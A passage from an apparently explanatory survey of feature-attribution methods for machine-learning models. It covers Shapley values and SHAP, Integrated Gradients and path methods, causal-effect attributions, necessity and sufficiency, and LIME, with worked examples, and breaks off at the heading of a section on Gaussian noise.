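We can treat a model as a game in which the features are the players and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, minus its output when none are. By the 1980s, statisticians were averaging over orders in this way to divide a regression's explanatory power among its variables. The method became popular for individual predictions after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations".

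Lundberg and Lee start from the form of the explanation. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. An additive explanation approximates the model by

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where φ₀ is the output with nothing present and φᵢ is the score of feature i. They show that six existing methods, including LIME and relevance propagation, give explanations of this form. They then state three properties and argue that only the Shapley values have all three.

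The first property, local accuracy, is completeness under another name. If a model's average estimate of default risk is 10% and its estimate for one applicant is 25%, that applicant's scores must sum to 15 percentage points. This puts every score in the same units as the prediction. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input get a score of zero, so a word that isn't in an email can't get credit for the email being classified as spam.

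Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. If a bank retrains its model to rely more heavily on debt in every such combination, the score for debt can't go down. Without this property, a developer comparing two versions of a model could conclude that a feature matters less in the version that relies on it more. Gradient times input lacks this property. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the feature in the model x₁² adds 1 and scores 2. Changing the model to 1.5x₁ raises what the feature adds to 1.5 but lowers its score to 1.5.

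Lundberg and Lee conclude from the theorem that any additive method not based on Shapley values must lack local accuracy, consistency or both. LIME's weighting of altered inputs, for example, was chosen by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee show that it does not produce Shapley values.

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is simple:

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

An applicant with average debt gets a score of zero for debt, and the size of the score grows in proportion to the debt's distance from the average. The formula is gradient times input with the average as the baseline. For other models, the scores depend on how v fills in the absent features, which the axioms don't specify.

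### Cutting features into slices

The game for x₁·x₂², with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), is a unanimity game. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Symmetry and efficiency alone determine these values, without additivity. The values are the same for x₁²·x₂ and for any other exponents, because all these models give the same game.

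This happens because the game leaves out everything the model does between the baseline and the input. Players can only join or stay out, so the game can't represent a pixel that is half as bright or an applicant who owes half as much. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter individually. Economists later used the extension to divide the cost of a shared project among participants who each demanded some amount of it.

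To apply the idea to a model, cut each feature's rise from 0 to 1 into m equal slices and treat every slice as a player. The slices of both features arrive in a random order, and a feature's score is the sum of the Shapley values of its slices. In the running example, a slice of x₁ adds (1/m)·(k/m)² to the output if k slices of x₂ have already arrived, and k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. Averaging over k and adding up the m slices gives x₁ a score of

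1/3 + 1/(6m)

With one slice, this is the ordinary Shapley value of 1/2. With two slices it is 5/12, and with ten it is 0.35. As the slices become infinitely thin, it approaches 1/3, while the score of x₂ rises towards 2/3.

When the slices are very thin, a random order mixes them so thoroughly that nearly the same fraction t of every feature has arrived at any given moment. Hart describes this as the law of large numbers at work. The model's input therefore moves along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Each thin slice adds its own thickness times the slope at that point, so the total for feature i is

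IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

This is Integrated Gradients. In the running example, the slopes at the point (t, t) are t² and 2t², and integrating them from 0 to 1 gives (1/3, 2/3).

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) developed the formula to address saturation. They took 30 random photographs, scaled the brightness of each from zero to its normal level, and tracked the output of GoogleNet, an image classifier. The output levelled off for every photograph, usually at about a fifth of normal brightness. In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, the pixels with the steepest slopes were mostly to the left of and above the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. The camera itself had large slopes only in the darker copies, and the integral includes those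 slopes.

### Path methods

Integrated Gradients belongs to a family called path methods. Choose any path γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0, ends at the input when t = 1 and never moves a feature backwards. The score of feature i is the integral of its slope along the path, times the rate at which the path changes that feature:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Every path method satisfies completeness. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the path is

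d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the scores on the right. The argument still holds if the path crosses the kinks in a ReLU network, where the slope jumps, as long as it doesn't run along them.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline belong to the same family if it includes averages over several paths. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, describe them as the average over n! paths, each of which changes the features one at a time in a different order. The running example has two such paths. On each path, the output stays at zero until both features have changed, so whichever feature changes second gets the whole rise. Averaging the two paths gives (1/2, 1/2).

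Sundararajan and colleagues use axioms to argue first for path methods and then for the straight line. Besides completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom, they require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores. They reason that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so the wiring in between should not affect the scores. Two training runs can also end with different weights that compute the same function, and the scores should not depend on which run produced the model. Relevance propagation violates this axiom, as its two different results for min(1, x₁ + x₂) showed.

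According to a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, only path methods and weighted averages of them satisfy all four axioms, though later researchers found errors in how the attribution literature stated and used such uniqueness results. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the straight line is the simplest path and argue that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that are interchangeable in the function. They acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over several paths, also pass this test.

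An argument from research on the internals of networks also rules out the averages. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organisation, considers how much each direction in one hidden layer contributes to the next. The activations of a hidden layer form a vector, which can be described using any set of perpendicular axes. If one axis points exactly along that vector, all the other coordinates are zero, so that axis should get all the credit. This holds for every network only if the path is the straight line, because any other path makes some of the other coordinates temporarily non-zero. The argument is good for hidden layers, whose axes are often arbitrary, but it has little force for a loan application, where nobody needs scores for mixtures of age and income.

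### One half or one third

Both methods divide the same rise of 1 but treat the joint effect differently. For any product of powers with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents. If the exponents aᵢ sum to A, then at a fraction t of the way along the line, xᵢ times the slope for feature i is aᵢ·t^(A−1)·f(x), which integrates to (aᵢ/A)·f(x) from t = 0 to 1. In the lopsided model with exponents of 100 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives shares of 100/101 and 1/101, while the Shapley values are still one half each.

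Ward and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same scores whenever the model is a sum of terms that are each either a function of one feature or a product of two. Both methods therefore divide the plain product x₁·x₂ equally between its features. The result doesn't cover the running example because of the square.

Someone who thinks the square should matter has to give up consistency. The models x₁·x₂² and x₁²·x₂ give the same game, so x₁ adds the same amount in both, whether or not x₂ is present. Consistency then requires that x₁'s score not fall when either model replaces the other, so its two scores must be equal. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a third in the first model and two thirds in the second. Consistency, Lundberg and Lee's safeguard for comparing models, therefore also makes the large assumption that nothing the model does between the baseline and the input can affect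 the scores.

Ward and colleagues point out that this assumption has an advantage. Shapley values don't change if someone replaces a feature with a nonlinear function of itself, such as debt with the logarithm of debt, but Integrated Gradients scores usually do. If y stands for x₂², the running example becomes x₁·y. Its output is the same in every case, but Integrated Gradients now gives (1/2, 1/2). The extra credit for x₂ came from the scale used to record it. The recorded scale may be natural enough for pixel brightness, where the path through darker images has a clear meaning, but the choice between dollars and logarithms for debt is often a matter of convenience.

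Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a harder case, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the entire rise of 1, because x₁ is the smaller feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output stays at zero if either is missing. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

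### Why defenders start from axioms

If we instead choose an attribution method because its results look right, it is likely to hide the mistakes that people use attribution to find. For example, a model may recognise a bird in a photograph by the branch it is sitting on. A correct attribution would then highlight the branch, even though a heat map that highlighted the bird would be more reassuring. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition.

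Tests have a similar problem. One common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients credited pixels on the leaf. The test would count this as an error, although the leaf may well have helped the network identify the butterfly.

Axioms avoid both problems because they don't refer to any particular picture or model. People can examine each axiom separately and trace a result they dislike to the axiom responsible, as with consistency and the square in x₁·x₂². Axioms also apply to models too large for anyone to have intuitions about. This is an advantage over the heuristic choices in LIME and early relevance propagation, but it helps only if the axioms describe importance.

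Even completeness is disputed. A commenter on the Apollo Research post thought that no sensible method could have this property and that people should stop asking for it. The author replied that scores with no fixed total hardly count as attributions, but added that both the property and the method were open to doubt.

### Fair shares and importance

Serrano applies the Shapley value to a parliament with 100 seats, where a law needs 51 votes. Two parties have 48 seats each and four have one each. The large parties get 0.3 each and the small ones 0.1, so a small party gets a third as much as a party 48 times its size. This makes sense as a measure of power, because the two large parties compete for the small parties' votes and a small party can refuse to cooperate.

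Shapley's *A value for n-person games* evaluates what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, assuming that players cooperate, that they can transfer what they earn, and that the value function represents the game adequately. Hart describes the value as an advance estimate of a player's expected payoff. An input feature such as a pixel can't choose whether to cooperate and has no claim to a share of the payoff. Kumar and colleagues argue that the properties that make the Shapley value a good solution for cooperative games don't make it a good measure of feature importance.

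One of their examples is a model that multiplies together independent features that average zero. If any feature is absent, the expected output is zero, so this is another unanimity game and all the features get equal scores. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. An equal split is fair to two business partners who can each block a deal, but equal scores don't show a user which value was more unusual or which one the output is more sensitive to.

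Kumar and colleagues also borrow an example from research on how people explain events. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to explain its long wings by citing the temperature, because the wings would have been normal without it but would still have been long without either one of the mutations. Kumar and colleagues see this as incompatible with dividing the outcome among all three causes. The conflict is milder than they suggest, since the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which also ranks the temperature first. But each mutation gets some credit, even though removing it alone would have changed nothing.

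Defenders can reply that the theorem is about the numbers v(S), not claims or bargaining, and that each condition can be read without reference to fairness. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the total being divided, and the null-feature axiom denies credit to features that the model doesn't use. Symmetry prevents arbitrary differences between features that are interchangeable in the value function. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) go further in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. They agree with critics that the game-theoretic axioms are an unintuitive guide to how attribution methods behave, and they propose "functional axioms" stated directly in terms of the model.

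Kumar and colleagues themselves describe a stronger reply, which they credit to Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, one of the inventors of Integrated Gradients. Like the usual argument for having a baseline, it rests on comparison. Shapley values can answer the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is a reference input. They then divide an actual difference between two outputs, much as cost sharing divides a bill. Kumar and colleagues still doubt that people want an average over every possible order, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others.

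The reply gives good reasons for completeness and for the null-feature axiom. If the question is why the output rose by 15 points, an answer should account for all 15 and give no credit to features that don't affect the output. But these two conditions give no guidance on interactions. In the running example, the plain answer to "Why 1 rather than 0?" is that both features were present and both were necessary. The Shapley scores of (1/2, 1/2) don't convey this, because the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 gets the same scores at the same input, even though removing one feature only halves its output and reduces the output of x₁·x₂² to 0.

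## Attribution as causal effect: interventions on a model's inputs

The functions x₁·x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)/2 have the same Shapley values, but removing a feature lowers their outputs by different amounts. The causal view of attribution uses these drops as the scores. On this view, a feature is important to the extent that changing it changes the output, and a score is justified if it equals the effect of a specific change to the input. Anyone who can run the model can then check the score. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, goes further and makes causality a requirement for any explanation of an algorithm.

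### Setting a value and observing it

Suppose a bank wants to know how income affects its model's estimates of default risk. It could average the estimates for applicants who earn 50,000. But people who earn that much may also owe less than others, so the average would reflect their debts as well as their income. The bank could instead change the income to 50,000 in every applicant's record, leave everything else alone and run the model again.

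E[f | x₁ = a] is the average output among the cases where x₁ happens to equal a, while E[f | do(x₁ = a)], written with Judea Pearl's do-operator, is the average output after someone has set x₁ to a in every case. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that this intervention leaves the joint distribution of the other features unchanged, including their correlations with one another.

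Causal effects are hard to measure outside a computer. Someone with a headache either takes an aspirin or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same headache. Researchers have to run trials or make assumptions about hidden common causes. With a trained model, they can run the same input twice, changing one number the second time. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a neural network as a structural causal model, a set of variables each determined by its causes through a fixed rule, possibly with some outside noise. Scientists usually have to discover these rules, but in a network the weights already specify them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that many rivals to the counterfactual theory of causation arose because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials, a difficulty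 that doesn't arise with networks.

### The effect for one input

The individual causal effect of setting feature i to a, for a given input x, is

ICEᵢ(a) = f(x with xᵢ set to a) − f(x)

Occlusion computes this effect exactly, with the baseline value as *a* and the sign reversed. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the scores are f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1.

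A gradient can also be read causally, as the individual effect of a tiny increase in an input divided by the size of the increase. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) extends this reading to Integrated Gradients, which adds up such effects along the path from the baseline to the input. Most of these interventions are on inputs other than the one the user asked about, such as darkened copies of a photograph.

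Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that these scores depend on the values of the other features. For the model x₁·x₂ with a baseline of (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature about 3.5 at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at the input (3, 100), although the feature's value and baseline are the same. They call this misleading. But raising x₁ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when x₂ is 5 and 100 when x₂ is 100, and someone asking about the second prediction presumably wants to know that. The objection holds only if a feature's importance should depend on its own value alone.

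### The average effect

To get scores of that kind, Chattopadhyay and colleagues average over the other features. With a fixed baseline, the average causal effect is

ACEᵢ = E[f | do(xᵢ = a)] − E[f | do(xᵢ = x′ᵢ)]

In the running example, suppose the feature we don't move is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by x₂², which averages 1/3. Moving x₂ from 0 to 1 raises it by x₁, which averages 1/2. The scores are therefore (1/3, 1/2).

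By default, Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract the average output over all the values the feature could be set to, rather than the output at a fixed baseline. They assume that each value in the feature's range is equally likely, which gives scores of (1/6, 1/3).

The obvious way to estimate E[f | do(xᵢ = a)] is to overwrite feature i in every training example, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. Repeating this for every feature and every value of a is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation. Let μ be the list of average feature values, with a in place of the average for feature i. They expand the network to second order around μ and take the average. The first-order terms vanish because deviations above and below the mean cancel, which leaves

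E[f | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼₖ ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ(μ) · Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

The covariances come from the training data, except those involving feature i, which are zero because i is held fixed. With x₁ set to 1 in the running example, μ is (1, 1/2) and f(μ) is 1/4. The second derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 and the variance of x₂ is 1/12, so the correction is also 1/12. The total is 1/3, which is exact because the model has no higher powers of x₂.

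Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues get the weighted sum they need from the outputs at points slightly to either side of μ. This cut the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds for a network that recognises handwritten digits. They repeat the estimate for a range of values of a and fit a polynomial to the results, which gives a curve of each feature's average effect at every value. In a network that identifies species of iris, for example, the curves show that small petals raise the output for one species and large petals raise it for another.

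The expansion assumes a smooth network. If a network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are before any final squashing step, its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the estimate is the output at the average input. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.6), with x₁ set to 1 and x₂ uniform, this estimate is 0, but the true average is 0.08.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sequences whose class depended only on their first three numbers. In one example, their method scored these numbers 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients scored them 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. Although the third number helped determine the class, replacing it with noise in a million test sequences changed no predictions. Replacing the second number changed 9 predictions, and replacing the first changed 1,956. These counts support the score of zero, but not their method's ranking of the second number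 above the first. Integrated Gradients ranked the first number higher.

### Why the effects don't add up

The output of x₁·x₂² rises by 1 between the baseline and the input, but the occlusion scores sum to 2 and the average effects sum to 5/6. Deng and colleagues show that occlusion credits each feature with the whole of every interaction that involves it, whereas Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its features. Occlusion therefore counts the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ twice. The average effects don't sum to 1 because they mostly describe inputs other than (1, 1).

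Causal theorists don't see this as a fault. If a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, removing either would have prevented it, so each has the whole fire as its effect even though there was only one fire. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that completeness isn't relevant in a causal setting, because they are measuring the strength of each feature's influence, not approximating the network linearly.

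These scores can't serve as a breakdown. For example, an insurer that has to itemise a premium can't use two items that each equal the full premium. A causal effect is still the better score for someone deciding what to change, because it's the result of changing that feature while leaving the others alone.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Occlusion removes a feature from the full input, which tests whether the feature was necessary for the output. Adding the feature to the baseline instead tests whether it was sufficient. Pearl defines both as probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. If Alice took an aspirin and has no headache, the probability of necessity is the chance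 that she would have a headache if she had not taken it.

The two tests distinguish three models that have the same Shapley values. In each model, the output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), and each test gives the same result for both features.

| Model | Fall when one feature is removed from (1, 1) | Rise when one feature is added to (0, 0) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂² | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
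| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its effect when the other feature is absent and its effect when the other is present, so the value alone doesn't show whether the feature was necessary, sufficient or a little of both.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) show in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that, for any model with a yes-or-no output, the value function v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary at random. This probability measures how sufficient S is for the prediction, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the sufficiency of a set of other features. That differs from the probability that the feature alone would be sufficient, which is how Deng and colleagues summarise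 the link. For example, each feature of x₁·x₂² has a Shapley value of 1/2, although neither is sufficient alone.

Watson and colleagues prefer to report the sets themselves. Their algorithm searches for the smallest sets of features that are sufficient with at least a chosen probability. They applied it to a network that had wrongly classified the text "read book forget movie" as a positive film review. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough for a positive prediction, and replacing any one of the three made the prediction negative. The three words are jointly sufficient and individually necessary, like the features of x₁·x₂², and three separate scores could not show this. The result depends on the replacement word. They used "plate" instead of the network's usual placeholder for an unknown word, because the network classified that placeholder as positive.

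On credit and spam data, this search found sets that were more sufficient than the same number of top-ranked SHAP features, at every size tested. This is expected of a method that searches for sufficiency, but it is still a reason not to assume that the top three features on a list were enough.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

If it rains while a sprinkler is running, removing only the rain or only the sprinkler would still leave the grass wet. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use this case to argue that an explanation must consider changes to several variables at once. They define the natural total effect of a set of variables Z as the outcome that occurred minus the outcome that would have occurred if the variables in Z had taken values drawn from their usual distribution and every unobserved background factor had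 stayed the same. Because these factors are unknown, the definition averages over all the possibilities consistent with what was observed.

The counterfactual Shapley value of a variable is the amount it adds to this effect, averaged over every order in which variables can join Z. Lee and colleagues propose three conditions for such scores:

- **Causal admissibility:** a variable that could not have affected the outcome, given the observations, scores zero.
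- **Explanatory power:** a variable gets a non-zero score whenever any admissible method would give it one.
- **Normality:** other things being equal, a variable with a positive effect scores higher the more abnormal its value was. Lightning therefore explains a forest fire better than oxygen does.

Counterfactual Shapley values provably meet the first and third conditions, but meet the second only for almost all causal models, because a variable's positive and negative contributions can cancel exactly in the average. These results don't establish uniqueness, because doubling every score would violate none of the three conditions. Counterfactual Shapley values also sum to the natural total effect of all the variables, and requiring this would rule out the doubled scores.

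For a model's own inputs, the new definition often changes nothing. If the user can see every input, and setting one doesn't alter the others, there are no hidden circumstances to hold fixed. Counterfactual Shapley values then equal ordinary Shapley values that fill in absent features independently of the present ones. The definition matters when the variables are part of the process that produced the input.

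Lee and colleagues tested such a case with images of coloured digits. Hue was strongly correlated with the digit, but every zero was white. One classifier saw the colours and another saw only grey copies. Shapley values based on observed correlations gave identical scores for the two classifiers. A version based on average interventions correctly gave hue no credit in the grey classifier, but it still credited hue when the colour classifier recognised a zero, although changing the hue of a white digit does nothing. For a third version, based on counterfactuals, the data determined only a range for each score. For images of zeros, this range included the correct score of 0, which is better than the other two versions achieved but doesn't establish that the score is 0.

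Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) use the same values in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* to divide a reward among a learning agent's actions. They add a fourth condition, that an action with a larger effect on the outcome gets more credit when the baseline is the same. In one of their tasks, an early choice can lead to a branch where the reward depends on a coin toss and not on the agent's last action. The last action on that branch correctly gets zero credit, even when the toss is lucky.

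### Effects in the model and effects in the world

A model that forecasts rain from a barometer will change its forecast if someone turns the needle by hand, but this won't bring rain. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs fed to the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the model separates them. To predict the result, one needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how one feature affects another, such as how income affects debt. The result therefore applies only to the program's behaviour.

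Causal relevance in the world is a stricter requirement. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the real outcome unchanged. Such a feature can still be associated with the outcome and useful for predicting it. The barometer, for example, helps predict rain but has no causal relevance to it.

Occlusion, gradients, Integrated Gradients, the average effect as Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate it, and Shapley values with independently filled features change only the numbers fed to the model, so they can support claims only about the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports a loan experiment in which changing the features ranked highest by the intervention-based version of Shapley values lowered applicants' predicted risk far more than changing those ranked highest by the correlation-based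 version. This is good evidence about what drives the model's predictions, but it isn't evidence that the changes would have made applicants more likely to repay.

Even an applicant who cares only about the bank's decision may need to know how the world works, because changing one fact about a person's life often changes others. Watson and colleagues show this with a 23-year-old man whom a credit model had rejected. When they treated the features as independent, the suggested changes included a more skilled job, a shorter loan, or being 65 and owning a home. When they added a causal model in which changing one feature altered others, the suggestion that required the least change was to be 24. They assumed the causal model's equations for illustration, so the example shows how much the advice depends on those equations, but not which advice is right.

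*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) divides a feature's total average effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. The direct part is the effect of changing the feature while keeping the features it influences at their baseline values. The indirect part is the effect of keeping the feature at its baseline while changing the features it influences to the values they would take if it had changed. The paper describes the total as the sum of the two, but this may not hold when features interact. Suppose that x₂ always copies x₁, and the model is x₁·x₂². Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 then raises the output by 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero because each leaves one of the two factors at 0.

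Counterfactual Shapley values and the causal version of Watson and colleagues' search can support claims about the world if the user supplies a causal model of it. Lee and colleagues stress that data almost never determine such a model completely, because several models can fit the same observations but predict different effects for the same intervention.

### Backup causes

The main objection to single-feature interventions is that they can miss causes when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Mueller uses a standard philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Occlusion fails in the same way when it gives both x₁ and x₂ a score of zero for min(1, x₁ + x₂).

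Averaging over contexts can help. If x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the average of min(1, x₁ + x₂) from 1/2 to 1, so the average effect of x₁ is 1/2. But this works only because x₂ is sometimes less than 1. If x₂ equals 1 throughout the data, the average effect of x₁ is zero again.

Averages can also hide effects that occlusion would find. In the model x₁·x₂, suppose x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half, so the average effect is zero. These examples suggest that neither the average effect nor the occlusion effect is more faithful in general, although Deng and colleagues prefer averaging over contexts.

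In a related case, preemption, one cause blocks another that would otherwise have taken over. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. Researchers have found similar backup components in language models that become active only when another component is disabled. Mueller expects single interventions to find the first cause but to miss the backup until the first has been removed. If the backup compensated completely, single interventions would miss both.

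It's unclear how often the simultaneous kind occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. He also acknowledged that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable. But networks often keep working after researchers delete many of their weights, which suggests considerable redundancy.

One of Mueller's remedies is to switch inactive components on as well as switching active ones off. This tests for both sufficiency and necessity, and it finds both features in every model in the table above. It still fails for a model that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are present. Removing one feature when all three are present doesn't change the output, and neither does adding one to an empty input.

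Only changes to several features at once reveal the causes in that model. The Halpern–Pearl definition of causation allows for such changes. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that this definition improves on asking what would have happened without a single cause, because it considers a wide range of interventions that leave some variables undisturbed. For example, Suzy's throw does make a difference if Billy doesn't throw.

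Interventions on sets are as causal as interventions on single features, so the objection doesn't defeat the causal rationale, but it does make effects harder to turn into attributions. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets to change. Lee and colleagues prove that, in general, none of the effects of these changes can be inferred from the others, because for each effect there are two causal models that differ only in that effect. Any list of n scores must therefore summarize the effects, and running the model can't determine how to summarize them. In the two-out-of-three model, experiments can establish the effect of changing every possible set of features, but those effects are equally consistent with occlusion scores of zero for each feature and Shapley values of one third.

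## Attribution as an optimisation problem: surrogate models, masks and information

One way to summarise the effects of changing every possible set of features as one score per feature is to first decide what a good summary should achieve and write that goal as a loss, a quantity that grows as the summary gets worse. A method is then justified if its scores provably minimise the loss, and anyone who dislikes the scores can dispute the choice of loss.

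Most of this work takes prediction as the goal. A linear model is easy to read because each feature has one coefficient, so the idea is to find the linear model that best imitates f near the input and use its coefficients as the scores. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, write the general problem as

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, z) ], with z drawn from a neighbourhood of x

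Here G is the family of simple models, the neighbourhood is a probability distribution over altered copies z of the input x, and ℓ is the loss for one copy, such as the squared difference between f(z) and g(z). The smallest loss is itself useful, because if even the best linear model predicts f badly, no list of coefficients describes f well near x.

### LIME step by step

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the best-known method of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to need only a model's outputs. For a photograph, the steps are:

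1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Describe any altered copy by a list z of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each intact patch and a 0 for each patch that is greyed out.
2. Make a large number of copies with random patches greyed out, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
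4. Fit the linear model g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ by minimising the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over the copies, with at most K non-zero coefficients.
5. Report those coefficients as the scores.

For text, words take the place of patches. The limit K keeps the explanation short, but finding the best K patches exactly would take too long. LIME therefore picks K patches with the lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those patches by least squares.

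Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of new examples, but for one post LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is good evidence that LIME can find a faulty model, and the evidence doesn't depend on the exact scores, because anyone can confirm the fault by counting words.

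Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no combination of intact and grey patches can explain why. And if the model is strongly curved even close to the input, no linear model will fit. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

### The width of the neighbourhood

For x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, there are four possible copies. The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose that LIME uses all four copies, places no limit on the number of coefficients, and multiplies a copy's weight by q for each missing feature. The best fit then gives both features the same score:

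w₁ = w₂ = 1/(1 + q)

A very large σ makes q nearly 1, so the scores approach the Shapley values, (1/2, 1/2). A very small σ makes q nearly 0, so the scores approach the occlusion scores, (1, 1). With σ = 1, both scores are about 0.73. LIME can therefore agree with either method depending on σ, and few users have a reason to choose one value of σ over another.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the standard software computes for tables of numbers. It divides each feature's range into p bins, four by default, that each contain the same share of the data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature independently and draws a value from that bin. The linear model sees only whether each value is in the same bin as the original. When the width is large, the scores approach

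wⱼ = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | xⱼ in the original's bin] − E[f] )

By default, the square of the width grows with the number of features. A copy that differs from the original in every bin still gets about half the weight of one that matches it in every bin, so the weighting is only weakly local.

With many thin bins, the formula becomes the average output with feature j at its actual value, minus the overall average output. This is the default score of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. If both features in the running example are uniform between 0 and 1, it gives the same (1/6, 1/3). LIME's surrogate model and the average causal effect target the same quantity here, although they come from quite different arguments.

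Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the software's scores have several properties that the axioms require. The scores are linear in the model, they are zero for features the model doesn't use, and for a linear model each score is proportional to the feature's weight. But every input in the same set of bins gets the same scores, so completeness fails. For a model trained on wine data, one score changed sign as the width varied.

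The number of bins can matter just as much. Suppose a linear model gives a feature the weight w, the feature's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and its value in this input is 1. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, and the feature scores about 3.3w. With five bins, it falls in the middle bin, from −2 to 2, and the feature scores zero whatever w is. Garreau and von Luxburg object to the zero because it hides a feature that the model uses. A low score is defensible for a value this close to the average, since SHAP would give w, but the score should not change from 3.3w to zero when the model and the input stay the same.

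### Fitting a line under Gaussian noise

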